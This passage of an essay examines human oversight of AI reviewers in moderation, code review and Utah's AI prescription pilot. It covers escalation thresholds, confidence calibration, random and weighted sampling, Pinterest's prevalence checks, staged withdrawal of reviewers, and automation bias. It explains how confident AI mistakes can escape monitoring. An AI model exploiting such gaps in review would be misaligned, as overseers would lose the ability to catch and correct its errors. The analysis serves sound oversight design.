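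These methods work best on faults with visible symptoms and less well when a clear rule has a bad result. For example, two models would both classify a charity appeal as cold promotion, the log would show that the rule was applied correctly, and no incident would follow. A person reading the posts might notice that something was wrong, although an outside contractor may have no way to report it to the policy team.

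Lost feedback shows up as a faulty rule that stays unchanged while people keep making the same complaint in appeals. If the rule blocks people unfairly, the problem might become apparent within weeks. A rule that lets through a new kind of fraud could go uncorrected much longer, because those who benefit won't report it.

### People who can object

Routine review also puts many people in a position to see what an organisation is doing and to protest, as a front-line compliance officer did over Robodebt. If a platform tells its thousand moderators to remove all criticism of a business partner, any of them may refuse, complain to a manager or call a journalist. If an AI does the reviewing instead, one person can edit the prompt, and the new rule takes effect at once without anyone else's cooperation.

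In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) recalls from years as an engineering manager that conflict within a team was most likely to show up in code review. A manager who no longer sees those arguments, even minor ones, may miss an early sign of a deeper disagreement about the product. Cate also wonders how much of the current complaining about AI-written code is just grumpiness, and a team could reasonably welcome fewer quarrels over style.

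Resistance from reviewers isn't always admirable. The Dutch officials who gave a student less money because she could sew were also putting their own views ahead of the policy. And an objection achieves nothing if those in charge ignore it, which is how Robodebt kept going for years. But if no one in an organisation is close to the cases, its managers will hear fewer objections and may take the quiet as proof that the policy is working. This loss does harm only once someone issues a bad instruction, but it does so immediately, and no one can predict when that will happen.

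### What people gain when they stop

The first argument for automating the review of graphic material is moderators' health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that the work had harmed them psychologically. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a psychiatrist in a similar case in Kenya had assessed 144 former Facebook moderators and diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. They had volunteered from among 185 people suing the company, so the result doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general, only that many people were seriously ill after doing this job. Nothing that people learn or notice through routine review justifies exposing thousands of them to videos of killings and child abuse that software can recognise.

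Automation reduces that harm only if it takes disturbing cases away from moderators. Suppose a moderator reviews 500 posts a day, of which 25 are graphic. If an AI reviewer decides the easy cases and sends the moderator 150 difficult ones, 60 of them graphic, the moderator sees far fewer posts but more than twice as many graphic ones. Total exposure may still fall if the company employs far fewer moderators, but those who remain would have a worse job and the rest would lose their pay.

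Relief from tedium also depends on what replaces the old work. The Claude Code team wants to save people's attention for problems that only people can solve, and Osmani writes that having agents sort incoming changes to his open-source projects has changed how he spends his time. This benefits engineers who have interesting work waiting, but someone whose new task is to watch an AI reviewer and occasionally step in may be worse off. Bainbridge called such a job "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process back to manual.

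People can stay in practice without reviewing every case. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator where that is impractical. Similarly, a moderation team could spend an hour a day reviewing ordinary spam and harassment reports, perhaps from the sample that people already check for audit, and leave graphic material to software wherever possible. Engineers could each read a few of their colleagues' changes a week, chosen because the code is important to understand, even when the classifier has marked them as not needing a person's approval.

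## Which cases should reach a person

Premise 6 is that a system can recognise the cases that need a person and send them to one. If an AI reviewer gives a post a 55% chance of being spam, the software can hold it for a moderator. But suppose the reviewer gives a genuine appeal for blood donors a 98% chance of being spam. Nothing in the output suggests a problem, so the software removes the appeal and no moderator sees it.

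Escalation works for doubtful cases like the 55% post because the reviewer's output identifies them. To find the lost appeal, someone has to check high-confidence verdicts, chosen by a method that doesn't depend on the reviewer's confidence. Premise 6 is therefore largely true of cases the reviewer doubts. It is only partly true of confident mistakes, and only if the operator pays for independent checks.

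### Novel, rare, ambiguous and high-stakes cases

A novel case has relevant features that the policy's writers did not anticipate and the reviewer's training did not cover. Suppose a platform bans impersonation to stop scammers from posing as other people. A user then posts a recording that her family made for her late father's memorial, in which software imitates his voice reading a poem. The wording of the ban covers the recording, so an AI reviewer may remove it with high confidence, although nobody who wrote the ban had this kind of recording in mind.

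A case can be rare without being novel. An offer to sell carved ivory may come up only once a month, but if the policy names ivory, the reviewer has what it needs to decide. Novel cases can also be common. For example, a new scam may produce 100,000 posts on the day it appears.

The comment about the American government that Gemma and Qwen disagreed on, "Kill it with fire!", is ambiguous but not novel, since people who write policies on threats have long dealt with angry exaggeration. A permanent ban that would close someone's business is high-stakes, even if the facts and the rule are clear.

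These differences affect how an operator can find each kind of case. The operator can list high-stakes actions in advance and send all of them to a person, as the Claude Code team does with changes to billing. It can also count the cases in a rare category and examine them more closely. Ambiguous cases often produce low confidence or disagreement between two models, but novel cases may produce no signal at all. As Chakrabarti and colleagues note, the codes that platforms write for front-line moderators frequently include instructions on when to escalate a post, but these can cover only situations that somebody foresaw.

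### When escalation is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability that the AI reviewer's verdict on a case is wrong, and *L* the cost of a wrong verdict. If the operator accepts the verdict, the expected cost is *pL*. Sending the case to a person costs *c* for the review, and the person may also be wrong, with probability *h*. The expected cost of escalating is therefore *c* + *hL*, and escalation is worthwhile when

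*pL* > *c* + *hL*, or *p* > *c*/*L* + *h*.

With an error cost of 50, a review cost of 2 and a human error rate of 10%, the threshold is 2/50 + 0.10 = 0.14, so the operator should escalate any case with more than a 14% chance of a machine error. At 20%, accepting the verdict has an expected cost of 10, compared with 7 for escalating. At 5%, accepting has an expected cost of 2.5, while escalating still has an expected cost of 7.

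This is a version of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should leave one unread. Adding *h* accounts for human mistakes, so the threshold never falls below the human error rate, however harmful an error is. If *L* rises from 50 to 5,000, the threshold drops only from 14% to just over 10%.

The usual advice to send every high-stakes case to a person makes more sense when an operator can pay for better review. Suppose two specialists review a case carefully for 40 and are wrong only 2% of the time. If an error costs 5,000, they are worth using when the agent's chance of being wrong is above 40/5,000 + 0.02, or 2.8%. If an error costs 50, that threshold rises to 82%, so they would almost never be worth using. A case may also need a person for reasons unrelated to error rates, such as the need for someone with the authority to set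 a rule aside.

The human error rate, *h*, probably varies from case to case. If moderators are wrong about 30% of the posts that the AI reviewer rates as doubtful, the threshold for those posts is 34%. An operator should therefore measure *h* on escalated cases, because figures from ordinary cases will probably understate it.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a system along these lines for content moderation. They trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether a language model's verdict was right, using signals such as the probabilities behind the verdict and the model's own confidence rating. The combination gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty.

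The language model could also mark a case as inconclusive because of either the evidence or the policy's definition. If the evidence was inconclusive, perhaps because a transcript was missing, a senior reviewer would get the case. If the definition didn't settle the matter, the case would lead to a policy change or further training. This division is sensible because more evidence can't clarify what an unclear rule means.

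The escalation rule used by Bachar and colleagues depends heavily on the costs an operator enters. They set the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error, which they estimated from the business a company loses when customers leave. By that measure, a wrongly removed post costs nothing if its author stays on the platform, so the rule will send too few cases to people if the operator also cares about fairness to users. However, they counted every escalated error as caught, which makes human review look better than it is.

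### Why a confident mistake never reaches the queue

The rule depends on the true value of *p*, but the operator has only an estimate. Suppose the reviewer estimates a 2% chance that its verdict on a novel case is wrong, when the true chance is 40%. Because 2% is below the 14% threshold, the verdict stands. The expected cost is 0.4 × 50 = 20, whereas escalating would have cost 7, or 17 if moderators also found the case hard and were wrong 30% of the time. If 1,000 such cases arrive, the reviewer will get about 400 wrong and moderators will see none of them.

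Lowering the threshold would catch this case, but the operator would have to escalate everything with an estimated error of 2% or more. If the reviewer gives most ordinary posts a similar estimate, people would be back to reviewing most posts.

Moderators see only the doubtful cases, so their queue would look the same whether the platform had received no posts of the new type or a thousand. Their managers may conclude from the queue that the system is working well.

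### What confidence scores are worth

A reviewer is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives a confidence of 90% should be right. To choose which cases to escalate, the operator also needs wrong verdicts to get lower confidence scores than right ones. A reviewer that was right 85% of the time and gave every verdict a confidence of 85% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help the operator choose.

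Recent studies have found that language models are generally too confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that the confidence of commercially available models exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated random baseline. An operator therefore can't assume that a more accurate model will give more trustworthy confidence scores.

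*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on moderation. It combines seven existing tests into a single task of flagging or allowing about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points on harmful items and 73 points on harmless ones, so its confidence was least reliable on the items it tended to get wrong.

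Hu reduced the overall calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 by fitting one correction to each model's probabilities. The correction made the average confidence more realistic but left the order of the cases unchanged. Any mistaken verdicts among the model's most confident stayed among them, and a platform that could review only the least confident tenth of its cases would review the same ones as before.

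Sending doubtful items to people still helped. For every model, removing the least confident verdicts lowered the error rate among the rest, though the drop was much larger for some models than for others. The six models were fairly small and from older generations, so current ones may do better. Hu also tested GPT-5.4-mini, but OpenAI does not disclose that model's token probabilities, so an operator using it would have to rely on its stated confidence.

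*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) shows what useful but imperfect confidence looks like. One system was right on 69.5% of held-out moderation cases. It was at least 80% confident about 48.7% of them, and right on 84.5% of those. From these figures, its accuracy on the remaining cases was

(69.5 − 0.487 × 84.5) / 0.513 ≈ 55%.

The system's confidence clearly separated easier cases from harder ones, but 15.5% of its confident verdicts were wrong, above the 14% threshold in the earlier example. With the costs in that example, a person should review even the confident verdicts. In the benchmark's results for another system, Laya, low confidence was not a reliable way to decide which cases to automate.

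Asking a model to reason before it rates its confidence may help or hurt. Michael and colleagues report that reasoning models give more nuanced estimates, whereas Bachar and colleagues found that written reasoning inflated confidence and made calibration worse. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason why it might hurt. The patterns of internal activity associated with accuracy and with stated confidence were weakly aligned at first, but became strongly opposed when a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Operators can ask for the rating separately and test whether that works better on their own cases.

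### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

For novel cases, calibration needs to hold up when the material changes, because methods that improve it usually learn from one set of questions and an operator will then apply them to others.

Attempts to improve models' calibration have had mixed results. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports severe overconfidence in models without special training. One small model answered about 14% of mathematics questions correctly, with an average gap of 77 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Adding a separate model to assess confidence could help on familiar material, but the gains did not consistently carry over to unfamiliar programming and factual questions. *CALIBER* (2026) had more success, training models on mathematics and improving their calibration on two other sets of questions, although it concluded that calibration on unfamiliar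 material "remains challenging".

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee that assumes new cases resemble the old ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee no longer holds if the material changes. The method still worked fairly well when the language changed, with a calibration error of 0.08 compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. Confidence scores can therefore remain fairly reliable on unfamiliar cases, but an operator can't be sure in advance that they will.

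Most of this research uses questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. Even when the questions are new to the model, the testers know the right answers. With a novel moderation case, the policy team may not have decided on the right answer. Nobody can measure calibration on such cases until someone has found them and settled the verdicts, and by then the operator can add them to the policy. Better calibration will reduce confident mistakes, but an operator can't use it to work out how many remain.

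### Random samples

The simplest independent check is to have people review a random sample of all verdicts, including those the AI reviewer gave with complete confidence. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the error rate were 1%, the probability of finding no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if people check 300 cases and find no errors, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For a sample of *n* cases with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

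This is a useful result for a few hours' work, provided the people checking the sample are right. But on a platform that makes a million decisions a day, an error rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 mistakes a day. Those mistakes might also all fall in one small class of cases that the sample never included.

| Share of all cases in the class | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
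|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

Even 3,000 cases may not reveal a problem with a class that makes up 0.1% of the total. If the reviewer is wrong about 40% of that class, as in the earlier example, those mistakes make up 0.04% of all decisions. An operator would need to check about 7,500 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. At a million decisions a day, the reviewer would make 400 such mistakes.

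An operator can learn more from the same amount of work by taking extra cases from small groups. Suppose posts in one language make up 0.5% of the total. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 15 of them, too few to say much. The operator could check 300 posts in that language and 3,000 in all the others. If it finds errors in 10% of the posts in that language and 2% of the rest, the overall error rate is

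0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × 2% = 2.04%.

Simply pooling the two samples would give 2.7%, because it would count the small group far too heavily.

Extra sampling works only for groups that someone has defined, so it can't target a new kind of case. An operator can partly make up for this by sampling more heavily from whatever has recently changed, such as posts containing phrases that were uncommon a month ago. That would improve the odds of noticing a new scam, but probably not of noticing a single memorial recording.

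### Reference cases, second models and appeals

A reference set, or gold set, is a collection of cases for which experts have already decided the right verdicts. The operator runs the AI reviewer on these cases before launch and whenever the model or prompt changes. The operator should compare individual verdicts as well as the total score, to catch new blind spots like those in the updated version of Claude Code's auto mode.

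Reference sets are the best protection against drift, in which a reviewer's verdicts move gradually or suddenly away from the right ones. Drift can come from a change in the model, the policy or the content people post. A fixed reference set will reveal a change in the model. If the policy changes, experts have to revise the labels. If the content changes, the reviewer may still score well on last year's posts while misjudging this year's, so the operator has to keep adding recent cases. The set can't include novel cases until some other check has found them.

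Checking a sample of confident verdicts with a different model costs much less than human review, and people then need to read only the cases where the two models disagree. Models often share errors, however, so their agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. Two models that both lean towards removal, for example, are both likely to remove the blood-donor appeal. Choosing models that err in opposite directions may help. Kath and colleagues cite research in which some older models consistently labelled too little content as abusive, while others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much.

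Decisions overturned on appeal are confirmed mistakes, and several under one rule suggest a common cause. But they reveal almost nothing about cases the reviewer wrongly allowed. To find those, an operator has to look at victim reports, incidents and fraud losses, which usually come to light after the harm.

### How Pinterest samples its own content

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that combines several of these checks. It has run daily at the image-sharing platform Pinterest for more than a year. It does not decide what to remove. Its purpose is to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to content violating a given policy:

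prevalence = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ.

*C*ⱼ is the number of views item *j* received that day, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A violating image with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as one with a single view. User reports can't provide this figure, because some people look for prohibited content and don't want to report it.

Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. Across three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The calculation then corrects for the uneven selection. If one image was 50 times as likely to be sampled as another with the same number of views, the less likely image counts 50 times as much when it appears.

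At Pinterest, a language model labels each item using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Before relying on the results for a new policy, the company compares them with the majority verdict of three people and checks the model against a gold set. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the company periodically retests the model on refreshed gold sets.

These human checks matter most when violations are rare. If the model detects a share *r* of true violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable content, then

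measured prevalence = *r* × true prevalence + *f* × (1 − true prevalence).

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, the model finds 90% of violations, and it wrongly flags just 0.1% of acceptable content. Measured prevalence is 0.09% + 0.0999%, or about 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. More than half of the apparent violations are false positives, although the model is wrong about only one acceptable item in 1,000. If the operator knows *r* and *f*, it can recover the true figure:

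(0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.001.

To estimate such a small *f*, people have to check many items that the model marked acceptable. They would also find its confident misses among these items.

When prevalence changes by more than a set amount from one week to the next, the system alerts a member of staff. The model labels the same items again, and experts examine the apparent violations that influenced the result most. They also study violations that attract many views and keep reappearing in the daily samples. They decide whether each reflects an unclear part of the policy, which leads to a clarification; a new kind of threat, which leads to a change in enforcement; or a mistake by the model, which leads to a new reference case. This is a practical way to find new kinds of cases because it starts from what users saw and does not depend on the reviewer having doubts.

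The comparisons also show why the company repeats its tests when a model changes. In one policy area, the share of violations that Claude Opus 4.6 found was 14 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's share was 4 points higher. A single reviewer was also an imperfect standard, scoring about 3 points lower than a majority of three reviewers on F1, the combined measure of precision and recall.

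The method can miss confident mistakes. If Pinterest's safety models don't recognise a new kind of violation, they will give it a low risk score, and the system will seldom select it. In principle the correction keeps the estimate accurate over many samples, but on most days people may see no example of the new violation. An operator that wants to find new problems should therefore draw part of its sample without using the risk scores. Pinterest's system allows this, and the company sometimes does it as a check when it updates the scores.

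Pinterest also labels more content than most organisations could. It labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of the three policies, which lets it detect weekly changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%. Dobi and colleagues all work for Pinterest, which keeps the absolute levels confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much violating content its reviewers miss.

### Withdrawing people in stages

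A new AI reviewer has no record from which its operator could estimate its error rate. The operator can start by having people review every case, then reduce that review as evidence accumulates. Utah took this approach in a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
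| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every prescription after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions |

Published accounts differ on how often physicians review cases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians do the second-stage reviews daily and check a sample weekly in the third stage. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, describes reviews "at least weekly" in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third. The company says a physician also reviews every third-stage case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

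The company says the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians, cause no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state before it moves to the next stage. The first two stages must also last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. These conditions are better than a fixed timetable because human review continues if the results are poor.

The numbers still support only limited conclusions. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 0.6%. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of appearing among those 500. Agreement could also overstate accuracy if seeing the AI's choice makes physicians more likely to agree with it. To test for that, some physicians could choose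 a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

The pilot relies at least as much on its narrow scope. The system can choose only from pre-approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne or treat children. This limits the variety of cases and the harm that a confident mistake could do. A moderation system that must judge anything people post has no comparable protection, so 500 good decisions would be much weaker evidence that it is reliable.

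The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's output. The company therefore has a reason to look for mistakes that patients haven't noticed.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) has objected to the idea that anyone can identify routine cases beforehand. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes an earlier pilot with the company Doctronic as automating "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals". In a letter about that pilot, the Board argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or started taking a drug that interacts with the old one. Patients who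 keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

If the Board is right, a renewal may look routine only because nobody has asked the question that would reveal a problem. Software can ask about side effects and other medicines, and may do so more reliably than a busy clinic. But it can miss a problem that is not on its list, and a patient who feels well has no reason to report one. Reviewing only escalations and side effects would miss that patient. Reviewing a random sample might catch the problem, if the reviewing physicians reassess the patient instead of just confirming that the renewal followed the guidelines.

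A system that has reached the last stage may also need to return to an earlier one, because an update to the model, a new treatment or a different group of patients makes past results less relevant. The operator should decide in advance which changes will restore full review, because it will have a strong incentive to treat every change as minor once it has reassigned the reviewers.

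## What gives a human reviewer real authority

Premise 6 also assumes that a person who receives a case can decide it, but some human reviewers can do little more than confirm what the software proposes.

A human reviewer has real authority over a case if they can see the evidence, take the time to weigh it, overturn the verdict, suspend a rule that would defeat its own purpose, and have the correction applied to similar cases. Suppose hackers take over a bakery's account and post prohibited images, and an AI reviewer bans the account permanently. The person who handles the owner's appeal needs the login records, enough time to compare them with the owner's story, and the power to restore the account. If the policy requires a ban whenever such images are posted, they also need permission to set that rule aside. If the same hackers took over 300 other accounts, somebody should restore those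 too, without waiting for their owners to appeal.

The people who reviewed appeals over the Colombian police cartoon lacked the last of these powers, since each decision restored only one post. Similarly, the Australian tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals could reject individual debts but could not stop the government from calculating more in the same way.

These powers can be split between people. A moderator could establish the facts and ask a senior colleague to approve an exception. Requiring both to agree also makes favouritism harder. But the request has to reach the colleague in time for a decision to help the bakery.

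A reviewer who only confirms verdicts may still count as "in the loop". On Baum and Laux's definition, a compulsory click is arguably enough to qualify. The label therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome.

### Thirty seconds per case, and a penalty for disagreeing

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each case gets through 960 in an eight-hour shift and can read 120 words per case, at 240 words a minute. This reviewer may have real authority over simple spam, such as "Check out my Shopify course", but doesn't have time to open the bakery's login records, let alone compare them with the owner's statement.

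A 30-second average is less of a problem if the reviewer can spend ten minutes on one appeal and make up the time on easy cases. But if the next case appears automatically after 30 seconds, the reviewer has no real authority over complicated cases. Research on whether time pressure makes people defer more to machines is inconclusive, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Whatever the effect, reviewers need enough time to read a document before they can weigh it.

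Now suppose the reviewer has enough time, but each override costs one point in a performance review. Confirming a wrong verdict costs ten points if someone discovers the mistake, which happens 5% of the time. If the reviewer thinks the AI verdict is wrong with probability *p*, confirming it has an expected cost of

*p* × 0.05 × 10 = 0.5*p*.

That is never more than half a point, so the reviewer does better by confirming even when certain that the software is wrong. The reviewer has the formal power to overturn verdicts, but using it is irrational. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines an overseer's authority partly by whether "overriding carries no career cost under a throughput metric".

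Even a little extra effort can discourage reviewers from overriding an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An operator creates the same imbalance by requiring a written reason for every override but only one click to confirm the agent's decision. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove it.

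Overrides still need scrutiny, because reviewers can be careless or prejudiced. One way to check reviewers is to have a second person judge a random sample of both confirmations and overrides without knowing what the AI system or the first reviewer decided. This would be better than a target for the number of overrides, which would reward reviewers for rejecting correct verdicts.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

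Some researchers doubt that people can oversee algorithms effectively even under good conditions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably.

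Much of that evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice or miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Explanations of a machine's recommendations often don't help, and sometimes make people trust wrong ones more.

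People also reject good advice, so their discretion can introduce errors as well as remove them. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

Whether a reviewer improves accuracy depends on the balance between the two. Let *a* be the AI reviewer's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong verdicts that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right verdicts that the person spoils. The final accuracy is

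*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose an AI reviewer is right 95% of the time, and a human reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overturns 3% of its correct verdicts. Accuracy falls to 94.15%, because the AI reviewer's correct verdicts outnumber its errors 19 to 1. If the same person sees only doubtful cases, on which the AI reviewer is right 60% of the time, accuracy on those cases rises to 74.2%. It would still rise to 67% if the person wrongly overturned 15% of the correct verdicts on these harder cases. This is a reason to give people fewer and better-chosen cases, rather than remove them from review.

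Some of the evidence that Green collects is positive. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored families for risk. Most of the systems in the survey's examples produced a score or a match, whereas a language model can quote the sentence that led to its verdict. A reviewer can check a quotation more easily than a score, although fluent reasoning may make a mistake more convincing.

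Green also argues that oversight requirements make faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, but if it does, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness apply again.

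Green identifies a real temptation but doesn't measure how often a promise of human oversight persuades an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. The proposed remedy is sound however often this happens. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval. A company could similarly test its oversight by comparing its AI reviewer's accuracy with and without the human reviewer.

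### Why blame falls on the nearest person

A reviewer without authority may still take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation at the expense of someone who may have had little control over what happened.

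One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and a related reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this account left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored a recurring fault.

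Green describes a similar reaction after police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the companies behind the technology blamed its users. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but senior officers had chosen to rely on a system with that record.

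A moderator who confirms the bakery's ban after 30 seconds could end up in the same position. The company could truthfully tell the owner that a trained person had reviewed the case. To assign responsibility fairly, the company would need to record what the moderator could see, how long they had, and who set the quota.

### Recent experiments with AI advice

Language models give better advice than most of the systems Green discusses, so newer experiments are a better guide to today's AI reviewers. The most detailed is reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 dermatology physicians were each given 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer.

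Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was right and the AI system was wrong, the result depended heavily on the citations:

| Physician's view of the AI system's sources | Cases | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports its wrong answer | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| None supports its wrong answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |

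Citations also helped physicians accept good advice. When physicians were wrong and the AI system was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it, compared with 34% if none did. Checking sources was therefore sensible, but it worked badly when a wrong answer came with a plausible source. The number of cases is small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random, so questions with misleading sources may have been harder.

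The physicians may also have lowered the AI system's accuracy. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, it was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Sources supported its answer on 80.2% of those questions, which implies an accuracy of

0.802 × 92.9% + 0.198 × 65.8% ≈ 87.5%.

That is higher than the physicians' final 82.6%, although their figure covers the full set of questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2026 randomised trial, in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses but doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

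Experience reduces automation bias without eliminating it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, in which an AI system's suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. The wrong suggestions cut inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' share from 82.3% to 45.5%.

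*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with West Point cadets. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An operator's reviewers may therefore trust the AI system too little rather than too much, and warning them about automation bias could make that worse.

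### Whether a better-designed role solves the problem

A natural reply to Green is that these failures come from badly designed jobs. If an employer hides the evidence, sets a quota and punishes disagreement, the poor oversight that results is the employer's fault and is little evidence of what people can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes this view and treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second. Its remedies include telling overseers explicitly that they may override the system, and training them on cases where it is known to be wrong.

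Some changes do help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide before seeing the AI system's recommendation. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. In the bakery's case, a link to a login from an unfamiliar country would probably help the reviewer more than a paragraph about why the account seems suspicious.

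Chanda and colleagues' experiment is a useful test of this reply because its physicians already had several of these advantages. They decided first, saw the sources, and were free to reject the advice. They still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI system's mistake. Deciding first didn't prevent these mistakes, though it may have prevented others, since the study had no group that saw the advice first for comparison.

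Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says how much is an open empirical question. One limit is that organisations often adopt an AI system because it is more accurate than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

The reply is strongest when the person has information or authority that the AI reviewer lacks. For example, a human reviewer can telephone the bakery's owner, who can produce identity documents, and a senior moderator can allow an exception that the policy doesn't mention. The person then doesn't need to be better than the AI reviewer at reading the same file. A second opinion on the same evidence is a much weaker safeguard, especially after hundreds of cases, when the person is likely to start approving out of habit, as happened in Anthropic's study.

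### Arguments for a human decision as such

The reasons given so far for having a human reviewer depend on getting better results. Some people think a person affected by a serious decision is owed a human decision-maker even if an AI reviewer would make fewer mistakes.

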